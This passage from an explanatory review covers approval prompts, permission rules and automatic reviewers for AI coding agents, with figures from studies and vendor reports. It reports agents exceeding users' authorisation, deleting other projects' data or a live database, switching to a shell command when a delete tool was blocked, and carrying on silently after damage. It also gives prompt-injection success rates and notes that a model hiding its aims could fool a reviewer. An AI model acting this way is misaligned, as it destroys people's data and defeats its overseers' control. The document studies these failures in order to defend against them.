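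Sixteen people used both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with the choices "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They granted a lasting permission in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary prompt and in 46.3% with ConLeash, but each ConLeash permission had a limit. Earlier decisions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no new prompt. Participants rated ConLeash as less disruptive, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

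This contrasts with Yan's experiment, where people left 81% of their rules at "ask". Li and colleagues' participants saw a specific request and could choose a narrow permission, while Yan's had to decide about all future spending or deletion at once. But Li and colleagues had very few participants, most of whom used AI agents daily. The comparison is also of the permissions people granted, not how many harmful actions they stopped, so it is better evidence about workload than about safety.

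Li and colleagues did test the software itself for safety by replaying 50 recorded work sessions. In these sessions, agents exceeded the user's earlier authorisation 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these cases, and Claude Code's auto mode flagged six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project. Auto mode allowed this because it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself and doesn't track the limits of the user's consent. A classifier that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands can therefore miss nearly all overreach of this kind. However, the test favoured ConLeash, because the researchers counted violations using the same definition they had used to build it.

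ConLeash lets the overseer choose among several *permitted sets* for one proposed action, but it doesn't offer a different action, such as moving the footage instead of deleting the backups. None of these experiments on software agents offered people alternative actions in place of a yes or no, and none compared all four forms of proposal directly. The closest evidence on alternatives comes from people choosing flight routes, labelling photographs and fighting simulated fires.

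## AI agents in use: what they ask and how people answer

Commercial agents rarely offer alternatives either. When a coding agent proposes deleting a folder, the user normally sees the command and a few options for approving or rejecting it. Agents also ask about things other than commands, and a single prompt often mixes two forms of proposal.

### What agents put up for approval

Wang and colleagues sorted the approval prompts in their 21 products by what the user has to judge. Most of the 15 products that have such prompts ask about one command or one call to another program at a time. This includes agents for the general public. Manus, which carries out tasks on a virtual computer, asks about terminal commands, and ChatGPT asks before it uses an "Action", a connection to an outside service. The main types are:

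| What the user judges | Example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A command | Manus asks to run a terminal command | Single proposal |
| A file change | Claude Code shows which lines it would change | Single proposal |
| A plan | The coding agent Devin submits a plan before starting | Single proposal that contains a permitted set |
| Wider access | OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks to edit a file outside the project | Single proposal if the answer covers one action, permitted set if it lasts |
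| A standing rule | Claude Code offers "always allow" | Permitted set |

A plan can contain many actions, but it is a single proposal because the user accepts or rejects the whole. It also works as a permitted set, since the agent decides how to carry out each step. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan also chooses how closely to supervise the work. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the user can start the work under automatic review, start it and approve each edit by hand, or keep planning and say what to change.

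None of the answers that Wang and colleagues list lets the user choose among several actions, so none of these prompts is an offered set. The most flexible answers let the user add comments or change the details of an action before approving it. This gives the user more control than a menu does, but they have to think of the alternative themselves. An agent can still offer a choice in conversation, for example by asking whether to clear the cache or move the footage. But according to Anthropic's documentation, automatic review also nudges the agent to keep working without asking such questions, so it may reduce the alternatives users are offered as well as the prompts they see.

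*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a prompt that mixes one-time and standing approval. A user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex showed a dense line of code and asked whether to run it. One option was to say yes and have Codex stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. That option would have approved a whole class of later edits along with the one-word change.

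The same action can also trigger a prompt in one product and not in another. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding agents and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before using their built-in tools to edit project files, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. The number of prompts therefore depends on which actions the developer decides need approval, as well as on how risky the agent's behaviour is.

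### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many click through without reading. But the company acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful overseer would approve nearly all of those too.

The approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests users catch. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful and users refuse three in a hundred. The approval rate is 97% whether the harmful request is among the three they refuse, for a catch rate of 100%, or among the 97 they approve, for a catch rate of zero.

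A high approval rate does not by itself show that an overseer is tired or careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reviews requests from Codex in place of the user. It approves about 99% of them, yet it refused 90% of the overreaching actions in a test. The evidence that people are careless comes from the planted-command experiment, in which testers caught only 14% of the dangerous commands.

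Doctors override most of the drug interaction warnings they get from hospital software, often for good reason, because a warning may concern a combination that the patient has taken safely for years. Someone has to review individual cases to find out how many overrides are mistakes.

The approval rate may have risen since Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which put it at 93%. If so, users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

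Anthropic reads the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people scrutinise them more, but a plan also gives users more to object to. If a plan had 16 separate parts and users objected to each one 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans without paying any closer attention than they pay to commands. Rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to revise it, since the "no" button in Claude Code is labelled "keep planning" and invites the user to say what to change.

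### Rules that let almost anything through

People who tire of approval prompts can turn them off for some or all commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

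The 5% and 43% could be shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly every hand-written rule was this broad, and in the second, about half were. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Counting less deliberate choices as well, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Some of those users may have been working on a disposable virtual machine, where the agent could do little harm, but the figures don't separate them from people who ran the agent on their own files.

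In Yan's short experiment, by contrast, participants rarely wrote rules that said "allow". People who answer prompts all day evidently become more willing to write them, and expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with restrictions off.

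A narrow rule can reduce approval prompts without allowing the agent to do as much. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends approving specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of every command that starts with "python". The office manager could let the agent empty the video cache without letting it run every program that could do so.

Access limits can also be too loose. Wang and colleagues report that Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025. They trace the deletion to the agent's *sandbox*, the restricted area it worked in, which gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

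### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

The user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, so nobody judged the action. In 31 cases, including six of those 80, the prompt did not show enough for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the code in that file will do.

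Other causes were more common. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software around it, such as filters and sandboxes, contributed to 218. When some agents could not delete a file with their built-in tool, they deleted it with a shell command instead. Better prompts alone would therefore not have fixed many of these problems.

In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the damage included data that nobody could fully recover. The agents were a poor source of warnings, because in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened.

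These figures don't show how often agents damage files. People post about disasters but not about the approval prompts that prevented them, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, more than any other product, but this may reflect how many people use it.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to let the user veto an agent's work after it is done. They built a file system called YoloFS that stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts them. The user then reviews the actual changes instead of guessing what a command will do. Later review can't undo some harm, such as a leaked password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

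In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, users had to step in less often than with the ordinary setup, and the agents succeeded just as often. On the office's shared drive, YoloFS would have saved the contracts, but the drive would have stayed full until the manager accepted the deletions. YoloFS can't hold back an email or a payment in the same way.

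### How automatic review works in Claude Code

Most developers have tried to reduce the number of prompts instead. Anthropic released automatic review to some Claude Code customers in March 2026 and to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and by late November it was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

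Wang and colleagues counted no product, as of April, in which a model checked the agent's actions against the user's intent, although some customers already had Claude Code's auto mode by then. Auto mode does exactly this, through the following steps:

1. Claude Code looks for a rule that the user has written about the action. An "allow", "ask" or "deny" rule usually settles the matter. However, auto mode ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one that covers every Python command.
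2. If no rule applies, actions that only read files usually go ahead, and so do most edits inside the project folder.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route or ask the user. The user can also look up the blocked action and approve another attempt.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on.

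If the classifier fails to answer, that counts as a refusal and the action doesn't run. When nobody is there to answer a prompt, as in a scheduled job, an agent that reaches the limit in step 5 doesn't run the blocked action but carries on with the rest of its work.

The classifier also takes into account what the user says in conversation. If the user writes "don't delete anything until I've looked", the classifier blocks deletions until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long one to save space. Only a written "deny" rule is certain to last. Permission has to be specific. Telling Claude Code that it can "force-push" (overwrite shared code) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch to overwrite.

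The classifier Anthropic first described works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the model considers the case again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic measured the effect on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed | Leaks missed |
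|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harm through. There were only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

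In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't mention overwriting the shared history. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the error is in interpreting what the user meant.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most blocks may be mistaken. If the classifier reviews 10,000 actions and ten of them are overreach, at these error rates it would block about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones, so five in six blocks would be wrong. This is tolerable because the agent can usually recover from a block with one more attempt, without affecting the user.

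The same error rate helps explain the limits in step 5. If false alarms were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all set them off about once in 16 million times, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false alarms in total. So three alarms in a row nearly always mean that the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden or that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic's documentation describes missing information as the usual cause.

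### Keeping the agent's explanations away from the reviewer

Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's own messages, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. In the experiments on steering, wording influenced people far more than position did, and this design removes the agent's wording. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic's engineers gave the classifier both the messages and the results, it did worse on their overreach tests.

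This means that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. Its reviewer sees some of the agent's messages and the results of its commands, but not its private reasoning. It therefore has more facts to work with and more exposure to persuasion. The two systems also differ in what they review and what happens after repeated refusals:

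| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What usually runs without review | Reading files and editing the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 in one turn |
| At the limit | The user gets prompts again | Codex stops the turn |

A Codex user can overrule the automatic reviewer's refusal, but only for that exact action and for one attempt. The reviewer then checks the action again and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users make that exception.

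OpenAI released automatic review for Codex in April 2026 but did not turn it on by default. According to a June version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, requests still went to the user unless they changed the setting.

### What is left for the person

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

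The permitted set therefore covered 93% of the actions, and the automatic overseer judged nearly all the rest one proposal at a time. The number of decisions left to the person fell from 720 to three. Where to set the sandbox's boundary is thus the most important decision in the system, because the overseer never sees what happens inside it. If the office's backups were in the project folder, Codex could delete them without asking anyone.

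OpenAI tested the reviewer's decisions mostly on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on attacks of this kind. The testers hid instructions in material that the agents would read, using 72 scenarios and trying each one ten times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

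| | Without review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so this test shows little about Anthropic's classifier. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps. The comparison between the companies may not hold for later versions, because the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

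### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted attacks can't measure how much harm happens in ordinary work. Anthropic looked for such harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

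This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not report how often its systems flagged each kind. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the result.

Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live systems. An agent on live systems can do more damage, such as deleting a database, than one in a test folder, so manual sessions could involve more serious harm even if both overseers were equally good.

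Another bias may work in the opposite direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If automatic sessions also contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, so comparing the modes per session makes auto mode look worse than comparing them per action would. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count the harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

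Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Some users instead decide what to review based on the kind of action. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro checks code reviews by hand before the agent sends them to colleagues.

The evidence on automatic review also comes mainly from programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and small teams, but its published safety figures cover only Claude Code. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, but someone whose agent sends the wrong email usually can't get it back.
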